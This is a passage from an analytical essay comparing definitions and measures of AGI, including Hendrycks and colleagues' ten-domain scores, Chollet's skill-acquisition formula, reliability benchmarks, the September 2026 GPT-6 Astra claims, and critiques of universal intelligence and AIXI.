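The definition is a set of task descriptions, with no fixed dataset or automatic scoring. A person grades the system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. High scores on an existing dataset are usually necessary but not sufficient, and the grader should reword questions in case the developer trained the system on them. This approach should keep the definition useful after particular benchmarks become too easy. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders can reach different totals. Their total for GPT-5 was 58% in the first version of the paper and 57% in a later one.

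*A Definition of AGI* predicted in 2025 that no system would reach 100% within the next year. In August 2026 its website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published scores are of little use for judging current systems.

The weights are open to objection because they are stipulated. CHC theory describes how abilities vary together among people, but it doesn't imply that hearing matters as much as reasoning. The narrower weights look even more arbitrary: planning is worth 1 point, the same as judging music or moving a mouse pointer quickly. Using human tests is also a choice, and an ability that everyone has to the same degree, or that no human has, won't show up in a study of differences between people. Goertzel, whom Musser interviewed, calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

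Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede the point about weights. They call their weighting "one of many possible configurations", say that others could be reasonable, and explain that equal weights emphasize breadth. They chose human abilities because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and that they left out physical skills. Partly for these reasons, they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

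The objection matters more for some conclusions than for others. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of domain weights could reverse their order. Doubling the weight of GPT-5's four best domains would raise its total from 57% to about 66%, and leaving out memory storage would raise it to 63%. The conclusion that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4 but well short of a well-educated adult therefore holds under many reasonable changes to the weights. But such changes would alter the exact figure, and they could easily reverse the order of two systems with different strengths, such as one strong in vision and one strong in memory.

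Researchers also disagree about whether a system should get credit for abilities that depend on workarounds. Developers often make up for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it a huge amount of text to read each time, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, takes nearly the opposite view. He told Musser that mastering language makes a much wider range of abilities possible, partly because language models can use other software where they are weak. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. A company that wants a job done may not care whether a model remembers yesterday's meeting or looks it up, as long as the workaround is reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that supplying large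 amounts of text is not a reliable substitute for memory, at least on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

### Average, weakest link or reliability

People who agree on the tasks and weights can still combine the results in several ways. The usual way is to average them, which lets a strength in one domain make up for a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on their own total score for this reason. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, even though its amnesia would severely limit what it could do.

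Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the ten scores. It uses a family of averages controlled by an exponent p. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is

((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. A system with scores of 100 and 25 would get 62.5, 50, 40 and 25 under these four rules. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. Applied to the earlier published scores, this method lowers GPT-5's overall score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

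Some of the detail in these numbers is artificial. GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with 0.000001, which gives a geometric mean of 16%. A replacement a million times smaller would have given about 4%. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning benchmark, but this is weak support because there is no reason to expect percentages on such different scales to match.

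The underlying complaint about averages is much stronger. Take a system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in the tenth, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues warn about. Its ordinary mean is 90%, its score on Fourati's measure is less than 40%, and its lowest score is 0. All three are calculated correctly, but they reflect different assumptions about how far other abilities can make up for a missing one. The right assumption may depend on the job. For example, amnesia would make a system useless as a personal assistant but would hardly affect its ability to translate short documents.

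One could also count the tasks on which a system reaches a required level of reliability. This can change how the invented systems rank. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the Learner leads the Specialist on both the weighted average and the lowest score (0.2 to 0). But if a task counts only when a system succeeds at least 95% of the time, the Specialist has one task and the Learner has none. The Specialist even ties with the Searcher, which is that reliable only on task A. The average and the lowest score can also produce different rankings. With weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the Specialist has a higher average than the Learner but still has a worse lowest score.

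Real systems show similar effects. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work independently on tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes at 80%. So whether it can do a day's work depends heavily on how often it has to succeed.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) studies reliability on much easier tasks. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions, in groups of one original and three close variants. The researchers wrote the originals to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense or perception, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

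The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all four versions of a question. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, with 92.4%. Some of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers instead of one. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its errors fall at random, it will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time.

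The gaps between models depended heavily on the scoring rule. Kelly and colleagues plot 12 models, including both leading models and faster, cheaper ones. When one success in four tries was enough, all 12 scored between 98.5% and 100%. Under the consistency rule, they ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

These percentages don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions whose original version at least one model in a test group had got wrong. People might not score 100% either. Most people can do the tasks, but one person wouldn't necessarily get every version right every time. The differences between models are harder to explain by these limitations, and they matter to anyone who wants to leave a model to work unsupervised.

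### Had AGI arrived in September 2026?

On September 3, 2026, near the end of a press briefing about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era." A reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement. According to Huxiu, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer connected to the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept, tied to OpenAI's mission. The agreement had once included a clause triggered by AGI, but the companies had replaced that clause with a fixed term. In an interview, Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

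NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" on September 6. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but he now pointed to a different standard, a list of ten tasks from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses him of moving the goalposts and says that several of the tasks sound more like superintelligence. It may be right about the tasks, but the accusation of moving the goalposts is weaker because the bet dates from the end of 2024, before either Astra or the ten-domain definition existed.

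The AGI Society, a research organization, responded on September 10 by comparing Astra with tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed over the years. It found no generally accepted test of AGI. The evidence for individual standards was mixed:

- Astra came close to a perfect score on two demanding benchmarks. It got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and 99.9% in one of two setups on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize, which runs that benchmark, said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", as Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* reports.
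- Success was only partial on several tests closer to office work. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.
- The Marcus–Brundage standard appears to be unmet. It treats success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. Marcus, whom *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes from around the time of the launch, knew of no AI that had managed even one.
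- OpenAI's own definition remained untested. The company has a benchmark of economically valuable tasks called GDPval, but the news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that it reported no GDPval result for Astra.
- For two older proposals the AGI Society cited only evidence about earlier GPT models. One is Turing's imitation game, better known as the Turing test. The other is the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from its design.

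These results don't support a claim that Astra met every serious standard, and they don't show that it failed every one.

Disagreement over whether AGI has arrived doesn't prove that it hasn't. People who use different weights, or disagree about whether a missing ability disqualifies a system, could go on disagreeing about a far more capable one. Huxiu draws the stronger conclusion that the disagreement is proof, arguing that a system that had reached AGI would end it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by Information Age, doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in the name.

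The AGI Society also raises the question of which system a claim is about. Within days of the two executives' statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The result is strong evidence of what OpenAI's models could do together. But all the definitions here give a score to one system, so a proof that another model found can't be credited to Astra.

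## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A definition based on task performance gives the same score to a system that worked out how to do a job and to one whose developers built in the solution. Chollet thinks only the first has shown any intelligence. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, calls automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence".

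### How developers can buy a skill

As Chollet argues, developers can increase a system's skill at a fixed task by giving it built-in knowledge or training data. Given enough examples, even a program that just looks up the closest stored case will do well.

Chollet has applied this argument to driving. He thinks a system trained on unlimited driving data could drive perfectly without having any general intelligence. Collecting enough data is difficult. In 2020 he cited Google research in which some 30 million road situations were far too few, while a person learns to drive in 20 or 30 hours. Someone who learned in California can also rent a car in Tokyo and cope with narrower roads, unfamiliar signs and traffic on the other side. Chollet would measure a driving system's intelligence by having it learn to fly an airliner and recording how much training data and human help it needed.

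Chollet takes the same view of language models. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that adding knowledge and ready-made solutions to a model makes it more skillful and more useful, but no more intelligent. There are infinitely many possible skills, so in his view a general system must be able to learn whichever one it needs.

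The argument is strongest as a claim about evidence. We can't tell from a score whether a system learned a task from three examples or three million, so judging how well it learns also requires knowing what it started with and what training it received. But this doesn't show that heavily trained systems learn badly. Patel suggested that training on more and more data might be what enables a model to learn new things quickly.

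### The system and the program it makes

Chollet's formalism divides what people usually call "the AI" into an intelligent system, which learns, and a skill program, which the system produces to handle one task. It attributes intelligence to the system and skill to the program. For example, an algorithm that trains networks to play video games is an intelligent system, and the finished network that plays one particular game is a skill program.

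A task supplies situations, the skill program responds to them, and the task's scoring function returns a score and feedback. In the training phase, the system uses the feedback to update itself and produce new skill programs. It then hands over a final skill program, which it cannot revise during the evaluation phase. The program's skill is its average total score over all the evaluations it might face. Each task also has a threshold, θ, the level of skill that counts as solving it.

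With language models, it isn't obvious where the system ends and the skill program begins. Patel's example was Gemini 1.5, which Google reported could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers when given a dictionary and a grammar book. If the intelligent system is Google's whole training process, the finished model is only a skill program, and the formalism doesn't separately score how well it learns. If the model itself is the system, the two books are its training data, and learning the language can count toward its score. Both readings are reasonable, so anyone applying the definition has to choose one.

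### Difficulty, built-in knowledge and experience

Chollet measures what a system has learned, and what it learned from, by program length. He uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), and a relative version, K(x | y), which is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it can consult y. K(x | y) is close to zero if y contains x in plain form, and about the same as K(x) if y is irrelevant. His reference point for these measurements is S, the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold θ in the evaluation phase.

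Generalization difficulty measures how much S differs from the simplest program that would have been good enough in training. Chollet illustrates the idea with three labeled points on a line. Suppose that a point at −5 is red and points at 1 and 2 are blue. A very short program fits all three by coloring positive numbers blue and all others red. A longer program also fits them by giving any new point the color of its nearest neighbor, which puts the boundary at −2. The two programs give different colors to every point between −2 and 0. If the test points there are blue, a system that uses the short program will fail.

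Writing R for the shortest program with a perfect record in training, the generalization difficulty is

K(S | R) / K(S)

If the nearest-neighbor program is 100 bits long and producing it from the short rule takes another 90 bits, the difficulty is 0.9. If the short rule had also been good enough for the test, the difficulty would be 0.

Chollet's definition is nearly the opposite of Υ, which rewards agents that guess the simplest rule. Chollet gives no credit for tasks where the simplest rule that fits the training data also passes the test, so an agent can show intelligence only on tasks where that rule fails.

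Built-in knowledge is the share of the solution that the system already has when training starts:

(K(S) − K(S | system at the start)) / K(S)

Built-in knowledge is 0 if the system has no relevant knowledge and 1 if it already contains the solution. If the developers installed a nearest-neighbor routine that accounts for 70 of the 100 bits, the value is 0.7. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a system that stores an encyclopedia is not penalized on a task that the encyclopedia doesn't help with.

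Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, also as a share of K(S). At each step, one calculates how much the latest data shortens the path from the system's current state to S:

K(S | system now) − K(S | system now, new data)

Experience is the sum of these amounts divided by K(S). In the example, the colors and positions of the three points could supply the other 30 bits, so experience is 0.3. A million irrelevant digits would add nothing, and neither would showing the same three points again to a system that remembered them. Repeats would count for a system that forgot the points, because the information would be new each time. So experience is not the same as the amount of data or the hours of practice.

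The final formula uses a stricter version of generalization difficulty, K(S | R, system at the start) / K(S), which also accounts for what the developers built in. With the nearest-neighbor routine built in, only about 20 bits are left to find, so the difficulty drops from 0.9 to 0.2.

### The formula

For each task, Chollet multiplies the value of the task by the skill required and by the expected ratio of difficulty to information. He then averages over a stated scope of tasks:

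I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ P(C) · GD / (B + E) ]

Here ω is the value of solving the task, and θ is the skill threshold. C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback in one training phase, and P(C) is its probability. GD is generalization difficulty, B is built-in knowledge, and E is experience. The sum includes only curricula after which the system reaches the threshold, so a system that succeeds after half of its possible training runs gets about half the credit, and a task it never learns adds nothing.

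GD, B and E are all fractions of K(S), so K(S) cancels out. This leaves the number of bits that neither the developers nor the simplest training solution provided, divided by the number of relevant bits the system started with or received. In the example of the three points, that is 20 / (70 + 30), or 0.2.

Suppose the three invented systems from earlier all come to solve a new task, D, whose shortest solution is 100 bits long. The task's value, the skill required and the probability of the curriculum are all 1.

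| | Specialist | Learner | Searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization difficulty | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Built-in knowledge | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Score | 0.05 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

All three end up equally good at D, so a measure of skill would rank them equally. The Specialist scores only 0.05 because its developers supplied 95% of the solution. The Learner started with little and used a modest amount of experience to reach a solution that was far from obvious in the training data. The Searcher ranks first because it did the same with a third less experience. It may have used a hundred times as much computation, but the formula leaves out computing time, energy and risk.

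A system that makes no random choices can score much above 1 only on tasks where more than one pattern of behavior is good enough. The Learner received only 40 of the solution's 100 bits from its developers and its training. If it makes no random choices, those sources completely determine its final program, so that program can't be the shortest solution and must be a different one that is also good enough. Many tasks allow this, because quite different programs can reach the same level of skill. But when only one pattern of behavior will do, built-in knowledge and experience have to add up to about 1 or more, which keeps the score from rising much above 1.

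### What the user of the formula has to assume

Someone has to choose the scope and put a value on each task, so the weighting problem from task-based definitions comes back. Chollet chooses a human scope because he wants to measure specifically human-like intelligence, and he gives no value to tasks unrelated to human life. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) ask whether humans are truly general and call AGI a flawed concept even in its most coherent form.

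Chollet agrees with them about humans. He points out that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page but bad at finding the longest one, though the two puzzles are mathematically very similar. In his view, a system can be general only relative to some scope. This makes his definition consistent, but it means that scores can be used only for comparisons within that scope. A system could learn protein chemistry or machine code far faster than any person, but this would not raise its score if the scope left those tasks out.

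The formula also assumes that the system returns to its starting state before each task. A person who has learned Spanish needs less practice to learn Portuguese, but if both languages are in the scope, the formula scores each as if the system had not learned the other. A tester could let the system keep its Spanish, but then the Spanish would count as built-in knowledge and would probably lower the score for Portuguese. Either way, making good use of earlier learning doesn't raise the system's score, even though the formula is meant to measure how well it learns.

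Finally, nobody can calculate the score, because it depends on K, so testers need substitutes. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), for instance, the ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It measures efficiency by counting the moves that people and AI systems need in unfamiliar games.

### Trouble with ratios

In *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue with a former student, Gurevich (2024) argues that the formalism is "not even sound in a sense". Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a constant, but Gurevich objects that this constant isn't harmless in a ratio.

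Suppose the generalization difficulty ratio has a numerator of 1 bit and a denominator of 100 bits, so the difficulty is 0.01. If we switch to a language in which every program must begin with an extra million bits of padding, the ratio becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, which is almost 1. The measured difficulty goes from nearly the lowest possible to nearly the highest, even though the task and the system are the same.

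The padding has an even larger effect on the full formula. Subtracting one length from another cancels it out of built-in knowledge and experience, but it stays in the numerator of the difficulty ratio. On task D, the Specialist's score would jump from 0.05 to about 10,500, the Learner's from 2.0 to about 25,000 and the Searcher's from 2.7 to about 33,300. The order would stay the same, but the Specialist's score would rise from less than 3% of the Learner's to 42%.

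Gurevich's student replies that one could fix a single language, chosen to contain as little built-in information as possible. Gurevich accepts this in principle. The problem also shrinks as solutions get longer. If the two lengths were 1 billion and 100 billion bits, another million bits would hardly affect the ratio. The choice of language therefore matters most for tasks with short solutions, including the small, clean puzzles that are easiest to use in a test. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) makes the broader complaint that both Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's are highly subjective, because they treat intelligence as a property of software that interacts with the world through an interpreter.

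Fixing the language doesn't make K computable, and Gurevich adds a proof that no program can even estimate it to within a fixed margin of error. Legg and Hutter answered the same objection by saying that a definition can be useful without being a test, and their answer works here too. Other researchers have looked for a similar quantity that they can measure. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) rates a task's difficulty by how much information a learner's inductive biases must contain for it to generalize well. Inductive biases are the constraints, besides the training data, that make a learner favor some solutions over others. If only one in a thousand of the candidate models generalizes well, for example, it takes about 10 bits to pick one out. By this measure, adding random noise to a task's inputs can make generalizing much harder.

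The first version relied on bounds, but *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) estimates the quantity directly by sampling. Both methods partly answer Gurevich. They replace the set of all programs with a specified set of models, which makes the difficulty measurable, but someone has to choose that set. They also cover only the numerator of Chollet's ratio. Measuring how much information a large trained system already has about a task is a separate and probably harder problem.

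Gurevich doesn't think the mathematics matters much to Chollet's approach. Chollet proves no theorems with it, and Gurevich sees it as inspiration rather than a foundation. The dialogue is much more favorable to the informal idea that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence, though Gurevich doubts that it is the whole of intelligence. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to. A natural answer is differences in how quickly people pick up unfamiliar skills, but nobody has calculated Chollet's score for any person, so there is no direct evidence that the formula measures those differences.

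### Do better learners deserve the higher score?

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions using criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Under these criteria, a good scientific replacement for an everyday concept should be exact, simple, fruitful and reasonably close to the original. Chen thinks learning efficiency is testable enough but fails mainly because it is not close enough to the everyday concept of intelligence.

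In one argument, Chen misreads Chollet's definition as assuming unlimited data and computing power, and objects that no real learner has them. Chollet argues against measuring skill because unlimited data makes skill meaningless as evidence of intelligence, and his formula divides by the information a system receives. The formula omits computing power, but that does not mean it assumes an unlimited supply.

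Chen also cites studies in which children learn better than adults. If intelligence is efficient learning, people must become less intelligent as they grow up, which Chen considers a clear conflict with the ordinary concept. But children may not be more efficient learners. They spend years surrounded by the language they are learning, so they may need more information than an adult to reach the same level, even if they end up more fluent. Psychologists who separate on-the-spot reasoning from accumulated knowledge also accept that reasoning tends to decline during adulthood, while knowledge keeps growing for much longer. The objection therefore works against anyone who uses "intelligence" for both, but someone who means only on-the-spot reasoning can accept the decline.

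Fast memorization adds almost nothing to a system's score under Chollet's formula. The formula measures information, not speed, and a task that requires only recalling stored items has a generalization difficulty of about zero. This answers another objection, that computers would count as far more intelligent than people because they can already memorize hundreds of thousands of items in a short time.

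Chen's objection about the shape of learning curves is stronger. Student A learns quickly up to 90% mastery and then slows down, while Student B starts more slowly but learns faster than A beyond 90%. Chen says that the definition assumes a constant rate of learning and can't rank them. Chollet's formula doesn't need a constant rate, because it measures only what a learner needed to reach a threshold. But A is likely to score higher with a threshold of 80%, and B may score higher with a threshold of 99%. The formula can therefore rank them only after someone has chosen the threshold, much as the alternatives to Υ need someone to choose a time scale.

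Chen also asks which kind of learning should count, since AI systems often learn from labeled examples and people mostly don't. In Chollet's terms, labels and observations both count according to how much information they give about the solution. This works well in theory, but a tester can't calculate those amounts and has to decide whether an hour of observation is worth more or less than a hundred labeled pictures.

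### The system that has nothing left to learn

The hardest case for Chollet's definition is a system that can already do everything. Its built-in knowledge would be close to 1 on every task and its generalization difficulty close to 0, so its score would be close to 0. The Specialist's 0.05 on task D is a small example of this. Yet most people would hesitate to call a system unintelligent just because it has nothing to learn.

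Crosby and Shevlin (2020) describe imaginary agents of this kind, called Resilient Experts, which have ample knowledge and resources in every domain. They were criticizing the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, but the example applies equally well to Chollet's definition. They compare these agents with bees, which navigate in sophisticated ways and rarely if ever lack the resources to do it. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, imagines a language model that answers every question in some field correctly and is then frozen so that it can never learn again. Ng would still call it intelligent in that field.

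Patel raised a practical version of this objection, asking Chollet why it matters how a model would handle unfamiliar tasks if it can see nearly everything in training. Chollet replied that no training set can cover everything, because there are infinitely many possible tasks and the world changes every day. In a static and predictable world, he argued, evolution would have encoded a perfect fixed program in our genes, as he thinks it has for many insects, and we would not have needed intelligence.

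The appeal to infinity isn't enough by itself. A short program can add any two whole numbers, though there are infinitely many pairs, because one method works for all of them. The appeal to change is more convincing. A system frozen in 2002 would contain no information about the coronavirus, however well its developers had trained it. But this argument is stronger in some fields than in others. The rules of chess hardly ever change, and a company that needs a chess engine has no reason to care how efficiently the engine learned.

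Ng proposes measuring both what a system can do at a given time and how well it can move on to new abilities when the demands change. A system can be excellent at one and poor at the other. Aguilera Briones similarly concludes that performance-based, psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one. This seems right. A Resilient Expert shows that people mean more by intelligence than efficient learning, but not that Chollet has measured efficient learning wrongly.

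The same feature of the formula makes testing difficult, because once the Learner has solved task D, its solution counts as built-in knowledge in any later test. If the Learner were tested on D again, it would score close to zero, even though it had become no worse at learning. A test of skill acquisition therefore has to use tasks that the system hasn't met, and testers have to keep inventing new ones, because developers can train on any task that becomes public.

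## Which environments count and how they are weighted

People who invent new tasks for a test have to decide which ones to include and how much each should count. Chollet limits the tasks to a human scope, and Hendrycks and colleagues use ten human abilities weighted at 10% each. Universal intelligence covers every computable environment and bases the weights on program length. If this worked, it would define generality without anyone having to choose what counts.

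However, program length depends on the reference machine. On the machine assumed so far, tasks A, B and C take 2, 4 and 7 bits to describe. A different machine might have a built-in command for C and none for A, making the lengths 7, 4 and 2 bits. The weights of A and C would then swap, and the three invented systems would get new scores.

| | Υ with lengths 2, 4, 7 | Υ with lengths 7, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|
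| Specialist | 0.008 | 0.250 |
| Learner | 0.270 | 0.101 |
| Searcher | 0.311 | 0.214 |

The Specialist goes from last place to first without any change in what it can do.

### Why the invariance theorem doesn't help

The invariance theorem limits how much a change of machine can alter K. A few extra bits hardly matter in a program a billion bits long.

Small changes in program length matter a great deal to Υ, because each extra bit halves an environment's weight. In the example, changing the lengths of A and C by only 5 bits each took A from 32 times C's weight to 1/32 of it. A change of 100 bits, the length of a very short program, would multiply or divide a weight by about 10^30. The environments that count most have the shortest programs, so a few bits make up much of their total length.

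*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that changing the machine affects prediction much less than it affects how an agent acts. Ray Solomonoff's ideal method predicts a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the data so far, giving shorter ones more weight. If a program did produce the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of K, the length of the shortest such program, so a new machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. A predictor can learn from every error because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If the agent's initial weights steer it away from some action, it may never get the evidence that would correct them.

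Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) showed that the choice of machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on one environment. For any environment, such as a game against a particular chess program, someone could design a machine on which the single symbol "1" produces that environment and a program for anything else must begin with at least ten zeros. The chess game then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have less than 1/1,000. An agent's Υ is therefore almost exactly half its result in the chess game, so Deep Blue would come very close to the highest possible score if it reliably beat that opponent.

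Legg and Hutter had already warned that the choice of reference machine could affect rankings. Hibbard concluded that this choice needs to be restricted, because otherwise Υ can end up measuring skill at one arbitrary task.

### How to make AIXI stupid

Leike and Hutter's results are more striking because they apply to AIXI, an agent that Hutter invented and that supposedly has the highest possible Υ. Their paper uses a version of Υ that discounts later rewards instead of capping the total, and it allows a somewhat larger class of environments. It describes two priors, or weightings of environments, that make AIXI perform badly.

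The indifference prior makes every action look equally good to an agent that cares only about a fixed number of rounds, say 200. Every program for the new machine must begin with 200 extra bits, one for each round. If the agent has two possible actions, a 1 swaps them for that round and a 0 leaves them alone. Every string of 200 bits is equally likely, so learning whether one round had a swap reveals nothing about the next. Doing nothing is therefore as good as any strategy. This machine is artificial. It has no programs of 200 bits or fewer, and the agent is no longer indifferent if it starts to care about more rounds while the machine stays the same.

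The dogmatic prior also works on agents with no fixed lifetime. For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, there is a strict environment that behaves like the usual weighted mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, the reward drops to zero permanently. Leike and Hutter call this "hell."

Suppose the strict environment gets a weight of 0.5 and the usual mixture gets 0.005. An AIXI with these weights considers the strict environment about 99% likely. Obeying the policy never changes this probability, because the strict environment and the mixture predict the same observations for an obedient agent. Disobeying has an expected value of less than 0.01, out of a maximum of 1, since there is only about a 1% chance that it goes unpunished. So AIXI obeys as long as the policy's expected value is more than 0.01. It would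 obey for 0.02 even if a forbidden action would have earned 0.9 in the true environment.

This can make AIXI do worse than chance at simple tasks. If the policy correctly predicts every third bit of a sequence, AIXI copies it and gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing gets half. In a room of slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that sometimes pays. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but never learns what other actions would have led to.

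Leike and Hutter draw three consequences for Υ:

- Take any reference machine. An AIXI built on a suitably chosen different machine can score as close as one likes to the lowest Υ that any agent could get on the first.
- Take any AIXI. Some weighting gives it a Υ as close to 0 as one likes, although the best agent under that weighting scores as close as one likes to 1.
- Take any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing. Under some weighting, its Υ is as close as one likes to the maximum.

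The proof of the second result is very short. It gives nearly all the weight to an environment that yields no reward forever if the agent's first action matches AIXI's, and full reward forever otherwise. The third result is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the maximum score under that weighting may be far below 1, so the idle agent may score badly and the best agent hardly any better. Each result also uses a weighting chosen to suit the agent, so none of them implies that an ordinary machine would rank AIXI below an idle agent.

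Hutter had also proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that this is true of every agent, so it does not set AIXI apart. If two agents differ, they must at some point make different choices after the same history. For each agent, there is an environment that produces that history and then rewards only that agent's choice.

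Together with Hibbard's construction, this means that for any two agents that ever choose differently in the same situation, one machine ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. The Searcher leads the Learner under any weighting of the three tasks because it beats the Learner on all of them. Across all computable environments, no agent has such a lead over another, so the Searcher's lead depends on someone having restricted the list to those tasks.

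### Trying to do without weights

When environments are weighted by simplicity, a finite number of them determines all but a tiny part of an agent's Υ, even though Υ covers infinitely many. This is true on every machine, not just contrived ones. Alexander (2019) points out in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet Υ depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The number 100 is only an illustration, and the right cutoff depends on the machine. For example, the machine that made AIXI indifferent for 200 rounds has no programs that short.

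Hibbard adds that Occam's razor is a rule for choosing explanations, and it favors short programs in that role. Here the programs are tests, and longer ones are generally harder, so perhaps they should count for more. But if infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, their weights must eventually shrink toward zero, so they can't keep growing with program length.

One alternative is to use a finite number of environments and weight them equally. Hibbard tried this with environments that have a fixed number of internal states. The current state and the agent's action determine the reward, the observation and the next state. He also required that no environment return to an earlier state. Under these conditions, every agent gets the same score.

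Suppose that all environments count equally, every reward is either 0 or 1, and no state ever recurs. For any state and action, each environment that gives a reward of 0 there has a counterpart that gives 1 and is otherwise identical. An agent can't tell the two apart before it reaches that state, so it is equally likely to get there in both. Afterward it can't use what it has learned, because it never returns to that state. Across all the environments, both rewards therefore come up equally often whatever the agent does, and a highly intelligent agent averages 0.5, the same as an idle one.

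The ban on repeated states is essential. In an environment with only one state, an action that earned a reward once will always earn it again, so an agent that remembers what worked will beat one that doesn't. Hibbard defends the ban by arguing that the second law of thermodynamics should keep the universe from ever returning to exactly the same state. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. A useful measure therefore has to give more weight to environments where past experience helps predict the future, which builds in an assumption about the world.

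Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to reject any definition that covers everything computable. They argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. Neither argument works against Υ. The theorem concerns equal weights, and Υ's weights are unequal. The energy argument assumes that each task needs its own share of effort, but one method can solve infinitely many tasks, as long division does.

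A tester could also avoid weights by giving each system its score on its worst task. Majumdar proves that this score is the most one can guarantee if the weights could be anything. Under this method, the Searcher gets 0.6, the Learner 0.2 and the Specialist 0. But adding one task that no system can do reduces every score to zero, so the results now depend heavily on which tasks are included.

Alexander's own solution replaces the weighted sum with an election. Each environment votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it, or for a tie, regardless of the margin. By Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a voting rule with finitely many voters must be a dictatorship, in which one voter's ranking always prevails, if it meets two mild conditions. It must respect unanimous preferences, and its choice between two options must depend only on how voters rank those two.

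A dictatorship, in which one environment decides which agent is more intelligent, would be a poor measure of intelligence, because for any agent there is another that earns the same reward in that environment by blindly replaying the first one's moves. With infinitely many environments, other voting rules become possible. Each corresponds to a free ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which groups of environments are big enough to win the vote. Free ultrafilters exist, but logicians have proved that nobody can exhibit one. There are also many of them, and they can rank the same two agents differently. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different ultrafilters may measure different types of intelligence. His method removes the weights, but somebody still has to decide which groups of environments win.

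### Looking for a better machine

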